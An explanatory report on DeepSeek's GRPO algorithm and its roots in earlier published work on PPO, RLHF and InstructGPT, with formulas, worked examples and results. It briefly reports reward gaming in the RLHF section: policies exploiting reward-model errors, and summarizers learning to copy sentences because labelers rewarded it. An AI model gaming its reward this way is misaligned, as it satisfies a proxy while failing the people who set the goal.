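# DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning post-training and what it owes to published PPO and RLHF research

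## Reinforcement learning for language models before DeepSeek: PPO and human feedback

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, neural networks that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and an experimental sibling called R1-Zero. Both learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, without any worked examples to imitate beforehand. The sources DeepSeek drew on are disputed. It openly credits the basic framework to papers from OpenAI and its collaborators.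 It also acknowledges that the web pages it gathered for pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denies having included such material on purpose. How much DeepSeek owes to competitors' outputs and unpublished ideas is much harder to establish than its debt to published research.

In this report, a step in DeepSeek's training is *inherited* if the company used it as others had published it, *adapted* if the company changed a published method, and *new* if nobody has pointed to a published precedent at that scale. The labels describe only the public record, so another laboratory may have run a "new" step privately years earlier. The definition of "new" mentions scale because almost any machine learning technique has some precedent in a small experiment.

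Most of the earlier research that DeepSeek's post-training draws on dates from 2015 to 2022. It covers Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm for updating a model from scored answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for turning human judgments into scores.

### The policy gradient

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has written so far. Reinforcement learning researchers call this mapping from text to probabilities a policy. The model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. A complete answer sampled during training is a rollout, and the number a scorer gives it is the reward.

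In ordinary training the model sees the correct next token and shifts probability towards it. A reward carries much less information. It marks the answer as good or bad overall, without showing which tokens deserve the credit or what better ones would have looked like. The policy gradient is a way of learning from such a signal anyway. For each token in a rollout, the training program works out how to change the model's parameters $\theta$ so that this token becomes more likely in this place. It then multiplies the change by a number that reflects how well things went:

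$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the token the model chose, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave it, and the expectation is an average over a batch of samples. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, also splits the formula into a direction and a score. A positive score makes the token more likely next time, and a negative score makes it less likely.

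In the simplest version, the score is the total reward of the rollout. The classic algorithm of this family is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) cites Williams for the fact that the method's estimate is unbiased, so with enough samples it points in the right direction. But the estimate is noisy, because the effect of each action gets mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. The noise gets worse as the sequence gets longer, and a language model may write a thousand tokens and receive a single score.

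Subtracting a baseline removes some of the noise. Suppose one answer earns 10 and another earns 11. With raw rewards, training pushes up the probability of both, and only the small difference between the two pushes carries any information. Subtract the expected score of 10.5 and the first answer counts as −0.5, the second as +0.5. This does no harm to the average direction, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1:

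$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A baseline that does not depend on the chosen token therefore multiplies a term that averages to zero. Subtracting the baseline leaves the advantage, which is how much better the answer or token turned out than expected.

The expected score has to come from somewhere. The usual solution before DeepSeek was a value model, also known as a critic. This is a second network that reads the text so far and predicts the reward still to come. If $V(s_t)$ is its prediction, then the change in prediction from one token to the next, plus any reward received on the way, gives a first estimate of how much that token helped:

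$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The language-model work described below sets it to 1, which means no discount. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, adds up these changes over the rest of the rollout and gives later ones less weight:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

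The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the value model. Suppose a model is halfway through a mathematics problem and the value model predicts a reward of 0.4. The next token starts a useful substitution, and the prediction rises to 0.7. The final answer is correct and receives a reward of 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the token's advantage is the change in prediction, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the actual reward minus the first prediction, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The $\lambda = 0$ estimate has little noise but is biased wherever the value model is wrong. Setting $\lambda = 1$ avoids this bias but adds a lot of noise, because the result depends on every later token sampled. Intermediate values balance bias against noise. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise, because more data will not remove it.

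### From trust regions to PPO

A policy gradient is reliable only for small steps, because it is computed from rollouts sampled from the old policy. Once the parameters have changed a lot, those rollouts no longer reflect how the model behaves. But sampling takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to make several updates from each batch.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits how far the policy may move in one update. It builds on a lower bound that Sham Kakade and John Langford derived in 2002 for how much an update improves a policy. The paper's version of the bound uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The new policy's true performance is at least its estimated performance minus a constant $C$ times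 the largest KL divergence from the old policy in any state. This constant is very conservative. With a discount of 0.99, it is 39,600 times the largest advantage, and a penalty of that size would allow only tiny steps. The algorithm, known as TRPO, therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence, which permits larger moves. The guarantee no longer strictly applies, but performance still tended to rise steadily in the paper's experiments.

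TRPO needs second-order optimization: it uses the curvature of the constraint as well as the slope of the objective. It also does not fit networks that use random dropout or that share parameters between policy and value model. By 2017 Schulman was at OpenAI. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to keep TRPO's stability with ordinary gradient steps. Their starting quantity is the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that produced the rollout:

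$$w = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

PPO maximizes the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of a batch, where $A$ is a token's advantage:

$$\min\big(w A,\ \text{clip}(w,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. The paper suggests 0.2 for $\epsilon$, the clip ratio.

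Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token that the updates so far have made one and a half times as likely, so the ratio is 1.5. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum picks 1.2. That is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the objective offers nothing for making the token more likely still. If the advantage is −1, the two terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum picks −1.5. No cap applies. This is the right behaviour, since the token turned out badly and the updates have nonetheless made it more common. The full gradient stays available to reverse the mistake. Ratios below 1 work the same way in reverse:

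| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | pushes it down |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | pushes it up |

The ratio can still leave the interval despite clipping. Clipping removes the incentive to raise this token's ratio past 1.2, but all tokens share the same parameters, so an update driven by other tokens can still push it past that limit. At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio equals 1, so clipping matters only when the trainer takes several steps on the same rollouts.

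Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, against 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best variant that used a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO won the most games when scored over all of training, but ACER, an older and more complicated algorithm, won more when only the final episodes counted.

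This is decent evidence about small networks that control simulated bodies (the robotics policies had two hidden layers of 64 units), but it is no evidence about language models. OpenAI still used the same $\epsilon = 0.2$ five years later on a model with 175 billion parameters.

### Learning the reward from people

PPO needs a reward, and for most of what people want from a language model nobody can write one down. The method that filled this gap began outside language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, came from OpenAI and DeepMind and started from a safety problem. It is hard to specify a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a crude attempt will often produce behaviour that scores well and misses the point. The authors connected this to worries about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our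 RL systems" and presented their method as a step towards addressing them. (Whether RLHF has served that aim on balance is still a matter of argument.)

Their solution was to learn the reward from comparisons. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds and picks the better one. A network, the reward model, then learns to assign scores that explain the choices. If the clips receive total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model predicts that the person prefers the first with probability

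$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison under the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which is based on an idea similar to Elo ratings in chess. While people went on comparing clips, a standard algorithm (TRPO for robots, A2C for Atari games) trained the policy to maximize the predicted score. PPO appeared a month later. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The experiments also showed that feedback has to keep arriving during training, since otherwise the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model.

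Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the approach over to text. They took a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, asked people to pick the best of four continuations or summaries, fitted a reward model and trained the policy against it with PPO. They also put a KL penalty into the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

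Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\rho$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty lowers the reward for any answer that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does. With $\beta = 0.02$, a value OpenAI used later, doubling the probability of one token lowers the reward by 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. Doubling the probability of every token in a 200-token answer lowers it by about 2.8.

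Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they measure its movement from different points. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that wrote the current batch, so its reference point changes with every batch, while the KL penalty limits total drift from a fixed starting model over the whole of training. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the outputs varied, it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model has seen examples and is still reliable, and in the style tasks, where people judged only style, it kept the text coherent and on topic. Because the penalty is part of the reward, it also affects the value model and the advantage estimate. DeepSeek later moved the penalty out of the reward.

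For matching a style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. For summaries, 60,000 comparisons produced what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. The models probably learned to copy because the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and some labelers checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The policy had learned what the labelers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. On one summarization task, the researchers and the hired labelers picked the same option only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

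Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed much of this with better data in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained labelers in detail, answered their questions in a chat room, and gathered comparisons in large batches between rounds of model training. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on this feedback, and people preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the original human summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference for the feedback models by about five percentage points. After this correction, people still preferred the summaries of the best model, which had 6.7 billion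 parameters, roughly 65% of the time.

In this work, the value model was a separate network from the policy, a choice that matters for what DeepSeek did. It began as a copy of the reward model, and all three models were the same size. In earlier practice, the policy and value model often shared parameters, so early updates to the value function could damage the pre-trained language model. The policy received a reward only once per summary, after finishing it.

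### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the procedure from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type. Their base was GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next token of web pages and, given an instruction, would often continue it as if it were the start of a web page. They called the result InstructGPT. Its three stages became the standard pattern for training assistants after pre-training:

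1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote these demonstrations, and the training set covered roughly 13,000 prompts.
2. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is a cheap way to gather them. The reward model learned from these with the same kind of formula as in 2017.
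3. In the reinforcement learning stage, the SFT model answered about 31,000 further prompts from customers, this time with no human labels. The reward model scored each complete answer, and PPO updated the policy.

The last stage used a clip ratio of 0.2 and a per-token KL penalty against the SFT model, with $\beta = 0.02$. The team trained on 256,000 rollouts in batches of 512, splitting each batch into eight minibatches and using each minibatch once.

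Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a few examples in its prompt. The effect of reinforcement learning itself is clearer from a comparison with the 175-billion-parameter model that had gone through only the first stage, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time. Imitation had already produced much of the improvement, and training against the reward model added a good deal more.

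These preferences came from a small group of labelers, mostly young English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who worked from OpenAI's instructions. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data, reached similar verdicts, so the model had not just fitted the tastes of the first group. But it followed users' wishes rather literally, including harmful ones, because the labelers had put helpfulness first when they judged training data.

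Reinforcement learning also lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks for reading comprehension and translation, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". Strengthening the KL penalty did not fix this, even at a hundred times the usual strength. Mixing in some of the original pre-training text during the PPO stage recovered most of the lost performance.

In 2022 the whole procedure was a finishing step that took little computation compared with pre-training. OpenAI put the reinforcement learning run for the largest model at 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3.

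### Four networks in memory

During its last stage the recipe keeps four networks loaded at once:

| Network | Job | Changes during this stage | Size for the largest InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the rollouts | yes | 175 billion parameters |
| Reference model | supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | no | 175 billion |
| Reward model | scores the finished answer | no | 6 billion |
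| Value model | predicts the reward from each partial answer | yes | 6 billion |

Each is a large language model or a close relative of one, and Lambert singles out the value model as the part that sets PPO apart from simpler algorithms. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that replaces the value model with the average score of a group of answers. The paper gives two reasons for the change. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes with the last token.

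The first reason, unlike the second, depends on the size of the value model, which varies between published versions of the recipe. Stiennon and colleagues used three networks of equal size. With a reference model of the same size, dropping the value model saves a quarter of the parameters and a larger share of the memory, because a network in training also needs room for its gradients. Ouyang and colleagues paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a value model of 6 billion, partly to save computation and partly because larger reward models trained less stably and made poor starting points for the value model. In that configuration, the value model accounts for under 2% of the parameters. DeepSeek's description is accurate for common practice, but OpenAI had already published a version with a much smaller value model.

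### What came from outside OpenAI

OpenAI assembled this body of work and is often credited with all of it, but many of the parts came from elsewhere. REINFORCE is from 1992. The objective that PPO clips goes back to Kakade and Langford in 2002, and Schulman and colleagues name it after Kakade and Langford's method. TRPO and GAE come from the University of California, Berkeley, though Kimura and Kobayashi had published the GAE formula in 1998, as had Wawrzyński in 2009. The Berkeley researchers claimed only to have analyzed the formula and applied it more widely.

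Learning from human feedback also came from several research groups. Three of the six authors on the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues worked at DeepMind. Christiano and colleagues state that their basic approach follows Akrour and colleagues, who learned rewards from human preferences in 2012 and 2014 on much simpler problems, and that they ask for comparisons in much the same way as Wilson and colleagues did in 2012. They claimed scale as their own contribution. Ziegler and colleagues credit the KL penalty to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues from 2017 and 2019. In 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues independently trained a summarizer against a reward model fitted to human ratings.

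The line between work done inside and outside OpenAI is blurry because researchers changed employers. John Schulman co-wrote the TRPO and GAE papers at Berkeley and the PPO and InstructGPT papers at OpenAI. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences while at DeepMind, and led the InstructGPT team with Ryan Lowe at OpenAI.

OpenAI's contribution is still large. It includes the clipped objective, the combination of PPO with a reward model and a large pre-trained language model, and the evidence that this combination works on real customers' requests. Along with OpenAI's papers, Ziegler and colleagues released code for reward modelling and fine-tuning, with a small model to run it on, and Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. Anyone trying to reproduce the method, including DeepSeek, could start from these.

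## GRPO: replacing PPO's value model with a group average

DeepSeek published GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) in February 2024, almost a year before R1. The algorithm takes up a few pages of *DeepSeekMath*, a paper about a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The paper deals at least as much with gathering 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but changes where the baseline comes from and where the KL penalty goes.

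### What the value model costs

A few months before *DeepSeekMath*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *ReMax* that the value model and everything needed to train it used 46% of GPU memory when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, compared with 4% for the reward model. They could run PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 80-gigabyte GPUs only by moving part of the training state off the GPU, which slows training. Without the value model, training fit in GPU memory and ran about 1.6 times as fast.

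DeepSeek also objected that the value model is hard to train with a single score at the end of each answer. If a 500-token answer turns out wrong, nothing in the data marks token 212 as the mistake. The value model can only learn this from many answers that went well or badly from similar places. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a model that reasons at length often goes back and corrects itself, so a bad start may still lead to a right answer, and the first half of the text is even less useful for predicting the final reward. The 2024 paper, whose answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, did not make this point.

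### From value model to group mean

PPO's value model predicts the expected reward on a question, $V(q)$, before the policy generates the first token, then revises the prediction as the policy generates the answer. GRPO estimates only $V(q)$, by sampling $G$ answers to the question from the policy and averaging their rewards.

The connection to PPO is clearest in the formula for generalized advantage estimation. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value prediction at that token, $r - V(s_t)$. Replacing every $V(s_t)$ with the same $V(q)$ gives every token of the answer the advantage $r - V(q)$. GRPO is therefore at the low-bias, high-noise end of the range that Schulman and colleagues described, with a value function that ignores the answer. It can't give more credit to the tokens that mattered, so a clever substitution halfway through a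 correct solution gets the same credit as the word "therefore".

DeepSeek then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For answer $i$ out of $G$, every token $t$ has the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The full objective puts this advantage into PPO's clipped expression, where $w_{i,t}$ is again the ratio between a token's new and old probability:

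$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(w_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

It averages this quantity over the tokens of each answer, and then over the $G$ answers:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model at that token. One training step goes as follows:

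1. The program draws a batch of questions, and the current policy writes $G$ answers to each.
2. A scorer gives every answer a reward.
3. Within each group, the program subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation and assigns the result to all tokens of the answer.
4. The optimizer takes one or more gradient steps on the objective, and the next batch begins.

*DeepSeekMath* gives another reason to compare answers within a group. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so their scores are most meaningful when compared among those answers. A score of 3.1 may be excellent for one question and mediocre for another, and subtracting the group mean adjusts for this.

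GRPO does not depend on where the rewards come from. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as needing no estimated reward model. That fits R1-Zero, but in *DeepSeekMath* a learned reward model scored the answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two upward pushes add up to 3.46, as do the six downward ones. Other results for the same eight attempts look like this:

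| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large push up, and a rare failure on an easy question gets a large push down. (Whether dividing by the standard deviation is a good idea is one of the disputes about GRPO.)

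In the first and last rows every reward equals the mean, so the formula gives 0/0. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. These eight answers take as much computation as any others, but the policy learns nothing about the task from them, and only the KL penalty still has an effect.

This happens often on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, about 10% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain none, as do 53% of groups of 64. GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and larger groups widen the range of usable difficulty. A learned reward model hides the problem because its scores almost never tie exactly, which leaves some spread to normalize even when all the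 answers in a group are equally good.

Larger groups also give a more accurate baseline. At a true success rate of 25%, the mean of eight answers is typically off by about 0.15, and the mean of 64 by about 0.05. But because the batch size is fixed, larger groups mean fewer questions per step. A thousand answers can cover a thousand questions once each, or about 16 questions in groups of 64.

### Moving the KL penalty into the loss

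GRPO subtracts the KL penalty directly in the objective instead of including it in the reward, as the InstructGPT recipe does. Including it in the reward would complicate group normalization, because each answer's score would combine its quality with its drift from the reference model, and both would affect the group's mean and standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as the reason for moving the penalty.

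The exact KL divergence at a token is an average over the whole vocabulary. A program that stores only the probability of the token actually chosen has to estimate it, and DeepSeek took its estimator from a blog post by PPO's lead author. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, started from the obvious estimate. Let $\rho$ be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. Then $-\log\rho$ is right on average, but it is negative for about half of the samples in Schulman's examples, while the true divergence never is. Schulman's remedy was to add $\rho - 1$. The average of this term under the policy is zero, because the reference model's probabilities sum to 1, so adding it introduces no bias. It does cancel much of the noise:

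$$D = \rho - \log \rho - 1$$

Since $\log \rho$ is never larger than $\rho - 1$, the result is never negative.

If the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the true divergence is 0.144. The simple estimate is 0.693 when the policy samples the first token and −0.405 when it samples the second. Schulman's version gives 0.193 and 0.095. Both estimates average 0.144, but Schulman's values are much closer to it. In his own test, with two normal distributions whose divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the simple estimate and 1.42 times for the improved one. When the divergence was 0.5, the gap narrowed to 2 times against 1.7.

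Schulman was writing about how to measure a divergence, and noted that in reinforcement learning it often serves only as a diagnostic. It still does. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, people who train models watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. GRPO asks more of the estimate, because the optimizer also follows its gradient. The appendix to *DeepSeekMath* works out the number by which training multiplies each token's push:

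$$\hat A_{i,t} + \beta(\rho_{i,t} - 1)$$

An unbiased estimate of a quantity does not necessarily have an unbiased gradient, because the policy that supplies the samples changes with the parameters. Averaged over the policy's own tokens, the second term is the gradient of the divergence from the reference model to the policy, not from the policy to the reference model. The two divergences are similar when the policy is close to the reference model, but differ more as it moves away. If the policy has made a token far more likely than the reference model did, $\rho$ approaches zero and the pull back towards the reference levels off at $\beta$. DeepSeek sets $\beta$ to 0.04, which is very small compared with an advantage of 1.73. The penalty in the InstructGPT recipe keeps growing with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so GRPO does less to restrain tokens whose probability has risen far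 above the reference model's.

A second condition is that the tokens must be sampled from the policy whose divergence is being measured; otherwise, according to the documentation of the machine learning library PyTorch, the estimate is biased. GRPO's rollouts come from the policy as it was at the start of the batch. The tutorial *From PPO to GRPO* points out that this makes no difference while the current policy is identical to that one, but after an update the KL term needs the probability ratio as a correction factor. *DeepSeekMath* took only one step per batch of rollouts, so the problem did not arise there. For R1, DeepSeek split each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 parts and updated the policy after each, and the published formula has no such correction.

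*DeepSeek-R1* defends the penalty's new placement with an argument that the 2024 paper does not make. PPO tries to maximize the sum of rewards over an answer, so a penalty on every token adds up, and longer answers are penalized more. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token and $\beta$ is 0.04, the total penalty is 0.4 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. For an answer of 10,000 tokens it is 4, which is more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The *DeepSeekMath* objective averages the penalty over the answer's tokens, so it is 0.0004 in both cases. This would be an advantage for a model that DeepSeek wanted to think for longer.

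The argument is plausible, but DeepSeek words it cautiously, saying that PPO's approach "may implicitly penalize the length of the response". It also fits the earlier paper's formula better than the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, which uses a single probability ratio for each whole answer and does not divide by length. Taken literally, the R1 formula also accumulates divergence over the answer. The size of the effect depends on $\beta$, which DeepSeek cut to 0.001 for R1. At that setting, the 10,000-token answer in the example would lose 0.1 under PPO's placement.

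### The DeepSeekMath experiment

DeepSeek started with a 7-billion-parameter model it had already fine-tuned on 776,000 worked solutions. For reinforcement learning, the team kept about 144,000 of the questions in that data, all related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They left out the rest to see whether the training would improve results on tests it had not covered. The policy generated 64 answers to each question, and training used a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a batch size of 1,024. If the batch size counts answers, as it does in *DeepSeek-R1*, each step drew on 16 questions. One pass through all the questions would take about 9.2 million answers, compared with 256,000 for OpenAI's entire InstructGPT run.

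| Stage | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with examples in the prompt | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| After GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% |

GRPO added about five percentage points on each test, using questions the model had already seen during fine-tuning. Scores also rose on two Chinese benchmarks outside the training questions, from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH and from 73.2% to 79.6% on MGSM-zh. On MATH, the final model came close to GPT-4's 52.9% and was far ahead of the best open model from another developer in the comparison, which scored 37.7%. Most of that lead came from the mathematical pre-training and the worked solutions, which had already put the fine-tuned model nine points ahead before GRPO.

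To see what reinforcement learning had changed, the team also sampled many answers per question and measured how often the most common answer was correct and how often at least one answer was correct (pass@k). Training raised the first measure but left the second unchanged. DeepSeek concluded that GRPO had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but had not extended its "fundamental capabilities". DeepSeek suggested that this may be because the questions all came from the fine-tuning set and the sampling method was simple, and proposed using harder, unfamiliar questions next.

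The experiment that introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO updated the policy only once after each round of sampling, so clipping, the feature that distinguishes PPO from older policy gradient methods, was never active. The experiment effectively ran REINFORCE with a normalized group baseline and a KL term.

### Rewards for single steps and repeated rounds

The results above come from outcome supervision, *DeepSeekMath*'s term for giving each answer a single score. The paper also tests process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning. GRPO normalizes these scores using the mean and standard deviation of all steps in all the group's answers. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end. If an answer has three steps with normalized scores of 0.5, −1 and 0.8, the tokens in the first step get 0.3, those in the second −0.2 and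 those in the third 0.8. Process supervision can therefore penalize a mistaken step in an answer that ends well, which outcome supervision cannot do. On a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, scoring each step gave better results than scoring only the outcome. DeepSeek nevertheless dropped step scores for R1's reasoning training, for reasons related to the reward model, not GRPO.

A further variant runs the training in rounds. As the policy improves, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human feedback during training in 2017 for this reason. DeepSeek instead trains the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of older data. The current policy also becomes the new reference model, so the KL penalty starts again from zero. Two rounds on the 7-billion-parameter model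 gave a clear gain, most of it in the first. R1's rewards for reasoning came from fixed rules and needed no retraining, but DeepSeek still replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

### Does it help to learn from wrong answers?

Rejection sampling is a much simpler way to use a batch of scored answers. It keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. *DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO and rejection sampling with one formula, which multiplies each token's gradient by a coefficient. Under rejection sampling, the coefficient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example with two correct answers out of eight, rejection sampling would discard the six wrong answers, while GRPO trains on all eight and makes the wrong ones less likely.

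The team compared the methods on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Ordinary rejection sampling, which draws all its answers from the model as it was before training, performed worst. An online version, which samples from the current policy, performed about as well at first but much better later, when the current policy had moved away from the starting model and made different mistakes. GRPO outperformed both. DeepSeek attributes GRPO's advantage over the online version to its graded coefficients, which reward and penalize answers to different degrees.

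The experiment does not isolate that cause, since online rejection sampling checked answers by rule while GRPO used scores from a learned reward model. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), from a team at the Canadian company Cohere, provided better evidence the same month. It compared RLOO (described below), which learns from every answer, with RAFT, which fine-tunes only on the best answer in each group. Both used the same reward model and the same number of samples. With four samples per prompt, GPT-4 rated RLOO's outputs above the reference texts 61.9% of the time, against 59.5% for RAFT, averaged over three combinations of model and dataset. With two samples the gap was wider, 61.3% against 56.1%. The outputs were summaries and chat answers, so the result may not carry over fully to mathematics, but it supports DeepSeek's interpretation that the discarded answers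 hold useful information.

### Earlier methods without a value model

REINFORCE never had a value model, and researchers had long looked for baselines for it that took little compute. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) credits 2014 work by Salimans and Knowles as the origin of one family, in which each sample's baseline comes from the other samples. The closest precedent for GRPO's baseline is from 2019. In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling trained a network to plan short routes through 20 cities, the travelling salesman problem. They drew several routes for each map and judged each one against the others. This method matched the performance of the single-sample baselines they tested with less data, and without training a second network.

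Ahmadian and colleagues brought this approach to language models under the name RLOO, for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". The baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO's mean includes the answer itself, which looks like a different design but is almost the same. A line of algebra shows that

$$r_i - \text{mean of all } G = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - \text{mean of the other } G-1\big)$$

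Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two methods therefore differ only by a constant factor, which is 7/8 for groups of eight and 63/64 for groups of 64. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

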